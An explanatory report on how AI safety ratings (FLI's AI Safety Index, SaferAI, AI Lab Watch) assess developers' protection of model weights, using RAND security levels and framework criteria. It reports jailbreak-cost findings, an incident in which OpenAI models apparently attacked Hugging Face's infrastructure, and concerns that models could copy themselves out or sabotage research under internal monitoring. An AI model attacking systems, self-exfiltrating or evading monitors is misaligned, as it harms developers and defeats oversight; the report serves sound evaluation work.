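# How independent AI safety ratings score developers' information security

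## What are AI safety ratings, and what does security mean in them?

An AI safety rating is a published grade for how well an AI developer manages the risks of its models. The raters are outsiders with no authority over the companies. They read what each company has made public, sometimes also send it a questionnaire, and turn their findings into letter grades or percentages. Three such scorecards have compared the leading developers since 2024: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition; the ratings of the French nonprofit SaferAI; and AI Lab Watch, produced by a single researcher.

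Each rating takes some account of information security, meaning the protection of a developer's weights, code, data and internal systems against theft, leaks and tampering. Outsiders have particular trouble judging this because a company that fully described its defences would help attackers.

### Model weights and who might take them

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued for protecting them in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training had cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the finished model, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also needs the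 architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might work it out from them.

A stolen model runs without the developer's filters and usage monitoring, which stay on the developer's servers. A leak also cannot be undone. One leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024, according to RAND, which cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Guarding the remaining copies of these open-weight models is pointless, and RAND leaves such models out of its analysis.

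Besides model weights, developers have other secrets to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes a large transfer easier to notice, whereas someone may pick up an insight from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

The people who might want either range from hobbyists, through criminal groups and industrial spies, to governments. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of someone else's, a practice called distillation that involves no break-in. In autumn 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for data on every known attempt to take their weights. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) reported on the letters in *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势*, adding that OpenAI and Anthropic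 had complained of distillation, while outright theft of complete weights remained fairly rare. That can only describe known thefts, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they were aware of had never become public.

Insiders don't need to break in either. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee days before his one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. They accuse him of planting a listening device in a conference room and communicating with a Saudi royal, ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). By late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. Because the alleged device would pick up conversations, the case is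 closer to theft of insights than to theft of weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. SL1 should hold against the weakest class and SL5 against the strongest. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of the measures listed |
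|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
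| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; specialised hardware for all external interfaces; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The wording is weaker for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. An operation in the top class of attackers might have the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion to spend on a single target. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

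Each level has a goal and a benchmark. The goal of SL3, for example, is a system that will probably withstand attacks by crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. The benchmark lists the concrete measures that RAND thinks such a system needs at a minimum. To compile these lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 ways to obtain weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. The experts helped estimate how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of carrying it out (a score above 1), and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

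The measures are an informed guess at what will achieve the goal, and the guess becomes less reliable at higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company may do everything on the list and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine.

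A company that says it is "at SL3" may mean that it has adopted the measures or that it believes it could withstand the attackers. The second claim is much stronger, and a rater who checks off measures has evidence only for the first.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a first set of detailed requirements for SL5, developed with AI companies and government partners as additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The document still says only that SL5 "could plausibly" thwart the strongest attackers, and it notes that SL5 needs many controls that it does not specify.

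### How safety frameworks tie security to capability

The security expected of a developer rises with the capability of its models. Companies usually say when their protection must improve in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which protections. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first pilot of such a policy began that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's latest ratings, counts twelve that have done so and six that have not.

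The core of a framework is a company's promise to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model has reached a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. The company names the capability and the threshold. Stelling and colleagues add that a sound framework should also commit the company to pause development or deployment if it cannot meet the required standard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to trigger stronger security.

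A worked example in SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* pairs "ASL-3", Anthropic's name for one tier of dangerous capability, with security level 4. Anthropic's ASL numbers and RAND's SL numbers are different scales, though they are easy to confuse. Anthropic's earlier policy promised that its ASL-4 security standard would protect model weights against theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* likens that standard to SL5 and calls the promise "not really credible" without more of a plan. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026.

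Many of these commitments are voluntary, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out, but the law has begun to attach consequences to them. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the authorities a framework. Outsiders cannot tell from these commitments or rules whether the promised security exists.

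### Other things that go by the name of security

Frameworks distinguish protection against theft from protection against misuse. METR lists "Model Weight Security" and "Model Deployment Mitigations" as separate components. SaferAI scores containment measures, which control access to the model itself, separately from deployment safeguards, which stop users from misusing a released model. In everyday usage, "security" can refer to either kind of protection.

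In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a "universal jailbreak" for each of four leading models. A universal jailbreak is a reusable trick that gets harmful answers to more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field such as biology or cyberattack. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its methods would probably cost more than $14,000.

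These numbers are useful for judging deployment safeguards, but every attack in the test consists of prompts to a model that its developer is running. The leaderboard has no data on whether somebody could copy the weights of any of the four, so a developer could rank first and still keep its weights on a badly protected server.

People also disagree about how much each kind of protection matters. FAR.AI considers safeguards the main barrier between the most dangerous capabilities and those who would misuse them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls misuse through a company's own service "relatively unimportant" compared with theft of model weights and models that pursue goals of their own. A rating that merged the two kinds of protection under one heading would hide that disagreement in how much each counts toward the average.

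Finally, "security" can refer to a model's own skill at breaking into computers. Developers test for this because most frameworks cover the risk of cyberattack. A high score is a warning about the model and doesn't measure how well the company guards its systems. Models have already used this skill in an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Hacking skill does affect weight security in two ways. It can trigger stricter protection under a framework, and a model that hacks well might try to copy itself out of the company, which SaferAI's definition of containment also covers.

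### The scorecards and their forerunner

Researchers scored companies on weight security before any of the three scorecards existed. In October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 best practices for AI developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day. A group of 15 researchers then gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points per practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues reported the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. One category was "Security controls including securing model weights". The reviewers were impressed by Microsoft's controls but wanted more commitment to measures such as multi-party authorisation. They connected Meta's lost points in this category with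 its policy of releasing weights openly.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored companies on whether they had kept those commitments. The lowest average score, 22.9%, was for securing model weights. The paper acknowledges that full openness about security practices could undermine them, so a low score may partly reflect information that companies were right to withhold.

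The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the current scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, first published it in late 2024, covering six companies. The July 2025 edition covered seven, and the December 2025 edition covered eight. The July 2026 edition grades nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. A panel of seven experts assigns the grades, using evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public material and a company survey.

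SaferAI has rated companies since 2024. It first scored them from 0 to 5, based on everything they had published, but changed its method in 2025. The ratings that Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) use 65 criteria and percentages. Stelling and colleagues apply that approach to the frameworks of twelve companies and use no other documents. They score Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, not the version that replaced it.

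Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the 2023 review, launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), Stein-Perlman described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". In May 2025, Stein-Perlman replaced the original scorecard with one redone from scratch, announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). The new scorecard covered seven companies and assessed whether they were preparing to protect weights and code even from the attackers that define SL5. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores date from before then.

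## How does the AI Safety Index take security into account?

The AI Safety Index has no grade for information security. Evidence about it appears mainly in one row of the sheets that the expert panel reads, mixed with evidence about deployment safeguards, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give that row. The current edition, which the Future of Life Institute calls Summer 2026, dates from July 2026. In early December 2026, the institute's homepage still featured it and listed no Winter 2026 edition.

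### From evidence to grades

The Future of Life Institute begins each new edition by choosing companies and indicators. In 2026 it considered the April 11 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and which companies were still investing in leading models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time but stayed in the index for one more edition.

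Staff at the Institute then collect evidence on each company for each indicator. They rely mostly on public material, such as safety frameworks, research papers, blog posts, interviews and the "system cards" that companies publish with new models. They add benchmark results from outside researchers and press reports about practices that companies have not disclosed.

The Institute supplements the public record with a survey, which it emailed to the companies on April 20. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Of the 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, 6 about outside testing of models before release, 3 about the use of new models inside the company, and 9 about the company's safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies may skip any question. The Institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies not to include confidential information, so a company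 could not use the survey to show the panel non-public evidence about its defences.

All of this goes into grading sheets, which are tables with an entry for each company and a short explanation of why each indicator matters. The Institute gives the sheets and the survey answers to seven reviewers, including professors of machine learning, specialists in AI governance and the founder of a youth advocacy group. None of their published biographies lists information security as a specialty, and the Institute acknowledges that the panel cannot cover every relevant field.

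Reviewers give each company a single letter grade for a whole domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. A written scale defines each grade in absolute terms, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A. In the Safety Frameworks domain, an A means a comprehensive framework with clear risk identification, thresholds, mitigations and governance, and an F means no credible framework. Security doesn't appear in the scale's description of any grade, so a reviewer who wants to take it into account has to treat it as one of the mitigations.

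The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may treat a weak security policy as a serious failing while another ignores it. The Institute then converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them for each domain. If three reviewers gave a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) in one domain, its domain score would be 2.43, a C+. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally, whether it has four indicators or ten. A company must reach a grade's numerical value to earn that grade, so OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

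The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Even if it published them, they would not show how the panel judged security, because reviewers do not grade anything smaller than a domain.

### Which indicators come close to security

The Future of Life Institute advertises the Index on its website as a rating of companies on "key safety and security domains". None of the Index's six domains or 37 indicators is devoted to security. The table shows the indicators that come closest.

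| Domain | Number of indicators | Closest to information security | What the indicator covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous Capability Evaluations | Whether the company tests its models for harmful abilities, including cyberattack |
| | | Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities | Rewards for people who find safety problems in a model's behaviour |
| Current Harms | 9 | User Privacy | Protection of users' data from extraction, exposure or inappropriate use by models |
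| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk Treatment | Containment measures, deployment safeguards, evidence of safety and monitoring |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Existential Safety Strategy | Plans for extreme risks from future AI, including plans for cyber-defence |
| | | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Controls on models that pursue the wrong goals while in use inside the company |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis | How well the company's policy protects staff who report concerns |
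| Information Sharing | 10 | Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | Whether the company reports serious AI incidents to governments and peers |

User Privacy overlaps with information security in protecting users' data, but it doesn't cover model weights. The indicator on bug bounties concerns problems "specific to AI model behavior", such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, rather than defence against hackers.

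The AI Safety Index's most demanding language on security is in its definition of Existential Safety Strategy. The Future of Life Institute says companies should have detailed roadmaps for defending themselves against terrorist organisations and well-resourced states, and should reach that level of defence before they develop critically dangerous systems. RAND also uses state attackers to define SL4 and SL5. But security is one item in a long list that also covers technical control of AI, the distribution of its benefits and the prevention of mass unemployment. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contain no roadmap for defending against such attackers. DeepMind's entry does mention "system-level security measures", but as a second line of defence against a model that pursues the wrong goals.

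Reviewers therefore find evidence on weight security mainly in Risk Treatment, which belongs to a domain that grades published frameworks. The Institute asks reviewers to focus on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments" in the Risk Assessment domain, and on demonstrated outcomes in Current Harms. The Index has no such requirement for security, so a developer can earn credit for a well-written promise alone.

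The Future of Life Institute lists 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition, in the same six domains. The 2026 edition kept all 35 and added two, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, both in the Current Harms domain. The December 2025 edition therefore had no separate security indicator either.

### What the sheets contain on each company

The Institute takes the indicators for Safety Frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel does the grading. SaferAI scores containment measures and deployment safeguards separately, while the Index combines them in one row called "Mitigation Measures", alongside extracts from European and American rules as background. Each entry condenses a company's framework into a few paragraphs, so a measure missing from the entry may still be in the framework.

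#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's entry is the most specific about security. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, last updated in April 2026, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Each has a matching security level:

| Capability that a model has reached | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
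| Help with cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | SL2+ |
| Acceleration of machine-learning research | SL3 |
| Automation of machine-learning research | SL4 |

The strictest protection thus goes to models that can do AI research, and no capability requires SL5. A model that helps people build weapons needs only SL2+, although RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders. "SL2+" is not one of RAND's five levels, and the entry doesn't explain what the plus sign adds.

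DeepMind adopts RAND's security goals and principles but not its benchmarks, so it can choose its own measures for reaching each level. This is reasonable, since a company may know of better measures for its own systems than those RAND lists, but it makes the promise harder to check. An outsider could ask whether DeepMind requires several people to approve sensitive access, which RAND lists for SL3, but can't easily test whether its systems would stop a crime syndicate.

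The entry also doesn't show which of these security levels, if any, DeepMind has reached.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's entry draws on the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and its March 2026 Frontier Compliance Framework. Both are newer than the policy SaferAI used for its latest ratings, so the two scorecards are based on different texts.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" for models that could help produce existing types of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For models that could help create new types, it promises measures at least as strong. For models that automate research in key fields, the entry lists five practices, including exploring "innovative security", monitoring AI development inside the company and publishing reports on risk.

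The entry doesn't explain what the ASL-3 protections are or which of them guard against theft. A reviewer who doesn't already know Anthropic's policy can't tell how strong the company's weight security is meant to be or compare it with DeepMind's levels.

The entry does mention the theft of model weights, but in a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers should be able to make a strong case that their models don't make individuals or relatively small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using a product or by stealing the weights. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's own commitments are less ambitious. The recommendation also leaves out theft by states.

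#### OpenAI

The row on mitigation measures has nothing about theft in OpenAI's entry. It describes how the company chooses safeguards against malicious users and against models that pursue the wrong goals. OpenAI's security measures appear in three other places in the sheets, under three different indicators:

- In a row on unknown risks, the entry mentions adversarial testing and bug bounties that look for weaknesses in OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems.
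- In a row on thresholds, it lists "security controls" among the protections that apply once a model reaches the capability level that OpenAI calls High.
- In a row on audits, it states that outside auditors must regularly validate those security controls.

OpenAI's requirement for outside audits matters most for this report's question of real protection, because it commits the company to third-party verification. The sheets on safety frameworks contain no comparable promise from any other company. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, not judge the results. DeepMind's framework describes no audit, although reviewers do see security levels for DeepMind and none for OpenAI.

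#### Meta and xAI

Meta's entry covers misuse at length but doesn't discuss theft of its models. The company lists filters, limits on how fast people can use a model, identity checks and monitoring for abuse as safeguards against cyberattack. It relies on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on blocking harmful answers to address chemical and biological risks. Meta wants these safeguards to withstand realistic attackers, including people who retrain a model after downloading its published weights. A thief could retrain a stolen model in the same way. The omission of theft has become more important as Meta has moved away from its earlier preference for open models. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

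xAI's entry names safety training, filters and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The Institute notes that xAI doesn't connect these measures to its risk thresholds. The entry contains nothing on information security.

Neither gap proves that the company's framework ignores the subject, because OpenAI's security controls are missing from the same row but appear elsewhere in the sheets.

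#### Companies without a framework

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute fills their entries with general pledges the companies have signed, and notes that these are only for reference.

The three Chinese companies signed commitments issued by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry. They pledge to detect tampering with training data, encrypt and control access to operational data, test their infrastructure with simulated attacks, and prepare for security incidents. These are ordinary information security measures, but they are more concrete than anything in the mitigation entries for Meta and xAI. The extracts in the sheets don't mention model weights, although weight security matters less for a company that publishes its models.

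Mistral signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which give "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of the measures a company should adopt. This example applies to every signatory and doesn't show what Mistral has done to secure its weights.

### How the reviewers used this evidence

The Institute publishes a summary of the panel's comments on each domain. In the summary for Safety Frameworks, reviewers credit DeepMind with a sound "RAND-based security-level mapping". No other comment in that summary is about protecting weights or internal systems.

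The praise is fair as a judgement of DeepMind's document. It uses a public scale that other companies could also adopt, and it clearly sets out more protection for some models than for others. Still, DeepMind received only a C in this domain, below Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+. Reviewers criticised it for lacking clear decision-making authority and any audit mechanism. The domain grade combines all these judgements, so the company with the clearest security levels in the sheets could finish third.

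One reviewer dismissed the commitments that companies without frameworks had signed as "generic and used only as a reference". The Institute says that signing them still raised those companies' scores slightly.

The Institute also gives every company recommendations. It advises several companies to make their risk thresholds measurable, and it advises DeepMind and Meta to set up audits. None of the recommendations is about protecting model weights, so a company could follow all of them and raise its grade without changing how it stores its models.

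### What the survey asks

The survey's questions on outside testing, internal deployment and safety practices do not cover how a company protects its weights, which security level it aims for or whether anyone has broken in. The survey could in principle supply such information where public documents lack it.

One of several related questions is about the access outside testers had before a model's release, and its highest option is direct access to the model's weights or internal workings. This access can make safety testing more thorough, but it also creates another way for the weights to leak. The survey has no question about how companies manage that trade-off.

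A question on emergencies covers whether a company can quickly withdraw a model or restrict what it can do, and whether it has rehearsed its response. These measures help when a model misbehaves on the company's own servers, but they don't stop a thief from using a stolen copy.

The questions on internal deployment are more relevant to weight security, because a model with strong hacking skills could become an insider threat. OpenAI wrote in its answer that a highly capable model might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research if it tended to try. The company uses another model to monitor its internal coding agents and flag actions that may break its security policies. This is useful evidence about one threat to the weights, but it doesn't cover human attackers.

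Companies also reported how far they had implemented their frameworks. DeepMind chose "fully implemented" and added that this covered everything required by its policy and "the risks we have detected". If that is correct, it has the security its framework requires for the capability levels it believes its models have reached. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", while OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". These answers are the survey's closest link between promised and actual security, but they are self-assessments and cover each framework as a whole, not security specifically. OpenAI's less confident answer could equally reflect a stricter reading of the question or weaker practice.

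At the end of the survey, OpenAI volunteered a note on security for reviewers considering its "overall posture and approach". It mentioned its bug bounty programme, its policy for outsiders who report weaknesses, and its grants for cybersecurity research, and pointed reviewers to a technical description of its measures. The note doesn't cover who can access the weights or how OpenAI stores them, but it shows that a company can volunteer some evidence on security without telling attackers how to get in.

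The Institute describes the 2026 survey as largely consistent with earlier ones. The main change was more detailed questions about whether outside testers are independent of the companies that hire them. Five leading companies took part, the same number as in the previous edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

### Why the Index looks at hacking risk instead

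In a section on the limits of its method, the Future of Life Institute gives "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" as an example of a critical practice that it cannot assess because companies rarely disclose the information. It says it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead of their investment in security.

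Those assessments concern a model's skill at hacking, not the company's own defences. A company could have good evidence about that skill whether its defences are strong or weak, and it could guard its weights very well without ever testing whether its model can hack.

For example, the Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Anthropic's published assessment of these abilities helps the public understand what the model can do and makes its theft a more serious prospect, but it doesn't show how hard the model would be to steal.

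The tests still matter for security, because a model's hacking skill can trigger stricter protection under a framework such as DeepMind's. A company that never tests for it wouldn't know when a model had crossed the threshold, so reviewers have reason to reward careful testing. But testing can only show that a company needs better security, and the Index has no evidence on whether any company built it.

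The Index can't confirm that companies which test their models carefully are also careful about security, because companies withhold the information needed to check. The two may go together, but in some cases there is reason to expect the opposite. The companies with the most capable models have the most to test and report, but they are also the most attractive targets, so they need stronger protection than others just to face the same risk of theft.

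Even figures on investment would only partly show how well a company protects its systems. A large budget doesn't guarantee good protection, and a smaller company may need to spend less because it has fewer systems to defend. The Institute also warns more generally that it cannot independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

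## How does SaferAI score security in companies' safety frameworks?

SaferAI scores security with a fixed formula, whereas the AI Safety Index's reviewers decide for themselves how much it matters. SaferAI's researchers score a company's safety framework criterion by criterion and publish their reasons, so anyone can recalculate the company's security score and see which promises contributed to it.

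### Four parts, 65 criteria and a percentage scale

SaferAI divides risk management into four parts, and each makes up a quarter of a company's overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including unknown ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, which warning signs it watches for, and how strong its protections must be once those signs appear.
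- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves and the checks on whether they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the company.

Stelling and colleagues took this structure from an earlier paper that some of them co-wrote, which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They split the four parts into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies on each. One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three parts, which include all the criteria specific to containment. Another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

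The reviewers choose from seven possible scores:

| Score | What the company's framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing on the subject |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some information, but little detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

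The steps between scores are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Deciding where one score ends and the next begins still involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues admit. Firm promises score higher than optional ones, so "we will" earns more credit than "we may consider".

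SaferAI's researchers look only at frameworks, so a score of 100% can show that a company has described its measures in an exemplary way, but not that it has put them in place. Semafor, however, explained 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own definitions encourage this reading, since its definition of 75% includes the phrase "Implementation appears thorough".

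### The criteria for containment

SaferAI describes a framework's commitments in terms of key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). A KRI is a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's result on a capability test, and a KCI is a measurable sign of how well the protections work. Once a model crosses a KRI threshold, the company must meet the matching KCI threshold. For example, Google DeepMind pairs a model that can automate machine-learning research with SL4.

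A containment KCI threshold is a goal, such as keeping the weights safe from organised criminals. Containment measures are the steps a company takes to reach that goal, such as encrypting the weights or limiting who can access them. RAND similarly distinguishes a security level's goal from its benchmark. SaferAI scores the goals under risk analysis and evaluation, and the measures under risk treatment.

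Five criteria are specific to containment:

| Subject | SaferAI's wording | Weight within its group | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in words | "All KRI thresholds have corresponding qualitative containment KCI thresholds" | 50% | 0.85% |
| Goals in numbers | "All KRI thresholds have corresponding quantitative containment KCI thresholds" | 50% | 0.85% |
| Definition of measures | "Containment measures are precisely defined for all KCI thresholds" | 60% | 2.6% |
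| Proof | "Proof that containment measures are sufficient to meet the thresholds" | 40% | 1.75% |
| Verification | "Strong third party verification process" to check that the measures meet the threshold | Replaces definition and proof if it is higher | Up to 4.4% |

Goals and measures together account for about 6% of a company's overall score.

To score high on definition, a company must describe its existing or planned measures for every threshold. Describing current defences in detail isn't enough if the company doesn't say how it will protect more capable models.

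The criterion on proof is the hardest to satisfy. Before a model reaches the capability in question, the company must give evidence that its measures will achieve the goal. A company that only has a process for gathering such evidence can get at most 50% credit.

For verification, SaferAI looks for an outside check, such as a security audit, done before a model crosses the threshold. It also expects the framework to explain how the company chooses the experts who do the check and guarantees their independence.

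The containment score is then:

**the higher of (0.6 × definition + 0.4 × proof) and verification**

These weights reproduce the published containment scores of all twelve companies. A company that described every measure perfectly would get 60% if it offered no proof, and 80% if it got the maximum partial credit for proof.

The alternative route through verification is a sensible way to handle secrecy, since a company can show an auditor the defences it can't publish. Stelling and colleagues argue that auditing can hold a company to account even without firm public commitments, because an auditor can check what the company does. In principle, a company could therefore get 100% for containment without publishing any measures, although SaferAI would be scoring the promise of an audit rather than its findings.

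The verification criterion has not changed any company's containment score so far. The highest verification score is 25%, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies get a higher score, 40%, from definition and proof.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 25% for verification, even though its framework requires outside audits of its security controls. The requirement covers models at the capability level that OpenAI calls High, but the framework gives no detail for Critical, the level above. A verification score below 50% does not raise OpenAI's containment score.

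Elsewhere, OpenAI gets some credit for audits. It has the top score, 50%, on a criterion about whether outsiders vet the company's methods for monitoring its protections. SaferAI also scores companies on their use of external auditors under governance. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 50% on that criterion in the text of their paper but 75% in the appendix. The paper contains several such mismatches, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

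Some other criteria combine security with further subjects. The largest, each worth 3.25% of the overall score, are these:

- whether the company justifies its pairs of capability thresholds and protections with an analysis of the risk
- whether the company promises to pause if it can't put the required protection in place

Anthropic also earned credit for outside validation of its risk analysis because of what it wrote about security audits, and its mandatory security training helped its score for risk culture. None of these scores measures security alone, because a company can gain or lose the same points for reasons unrelated to theft.

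### How Anthropic got its score

Anthropic's 40% for containment measures rests on its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which sets a security standard for each ASL tier.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy 50% for definition. They credited the company with "detailed ASL-2 containment measures across six categories" (supply chain, offices, workforce, compartmentalisation, infrastructure and operations), but found "only high-level outcome descriptions" for ASL-3.

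The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a grading sheet from an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index, describes the ASL-3 standard more favourably. It notes that Anthropic clearly defines which attackers the standard covers and which it doesn't. Both descriptions can be right, because naming the attackers gives the company a clear goal, but outsiders still can't tell which defences it will use against them.

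The gap affected Anthropic's latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had deployed under ASL-3. Anthropic's policy was most precise about the tier below that.

Anthropic scored 25% on proof that its containment measures suit the thresholds. The reviewers credit it with testing the measures, but object that it doesn't offer "ex ante proof". Tests can reveal whether existing defences work. SaferAI also wants companies to make the case in advance that planned defences will be strong enough for the models they are meant to protect.

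Anthropic again received 25% for verification because, according to the reviewers, its policy refers to "planned independent audits, though these are not yet committed to as mandatory". Anthropic wrote only that it expected audits to include independent validation of its analysis of threats.

The calculation is:

- Definition and proof: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 30% + 10% = 40%
- Verification: 25%, which is lower, so the containment score stays at 40%

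SaferAI then combines the containment score with scores for two other kinds of protection. Anthropic scores 40% for deployment safeguards and 14% for "assurance processes", which are ways to show that a model won't cause harm of its own accord. Containment and deployment safeguards each count for 35% of the total and assurance for 30%, which gives Anthropic 32%. Its risk treatment score is 41%, the average of that 32% and its 51% for monitoring. Anthropic scores 26%, 21% and 49% on the other three parts, so its overall score is 34%.

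Containment measures contribute 1.75 of those 34 points. Full marks for them would have raised Anthropic's overall score to only about 37%.

Anthropic scored lower on containment goals, at 30%. It received 50% for defining them in words and 10% for defining them in numbers. The reviewers note that Anthropic had set no containment goal for ASL-4, the tier above ASL-3.

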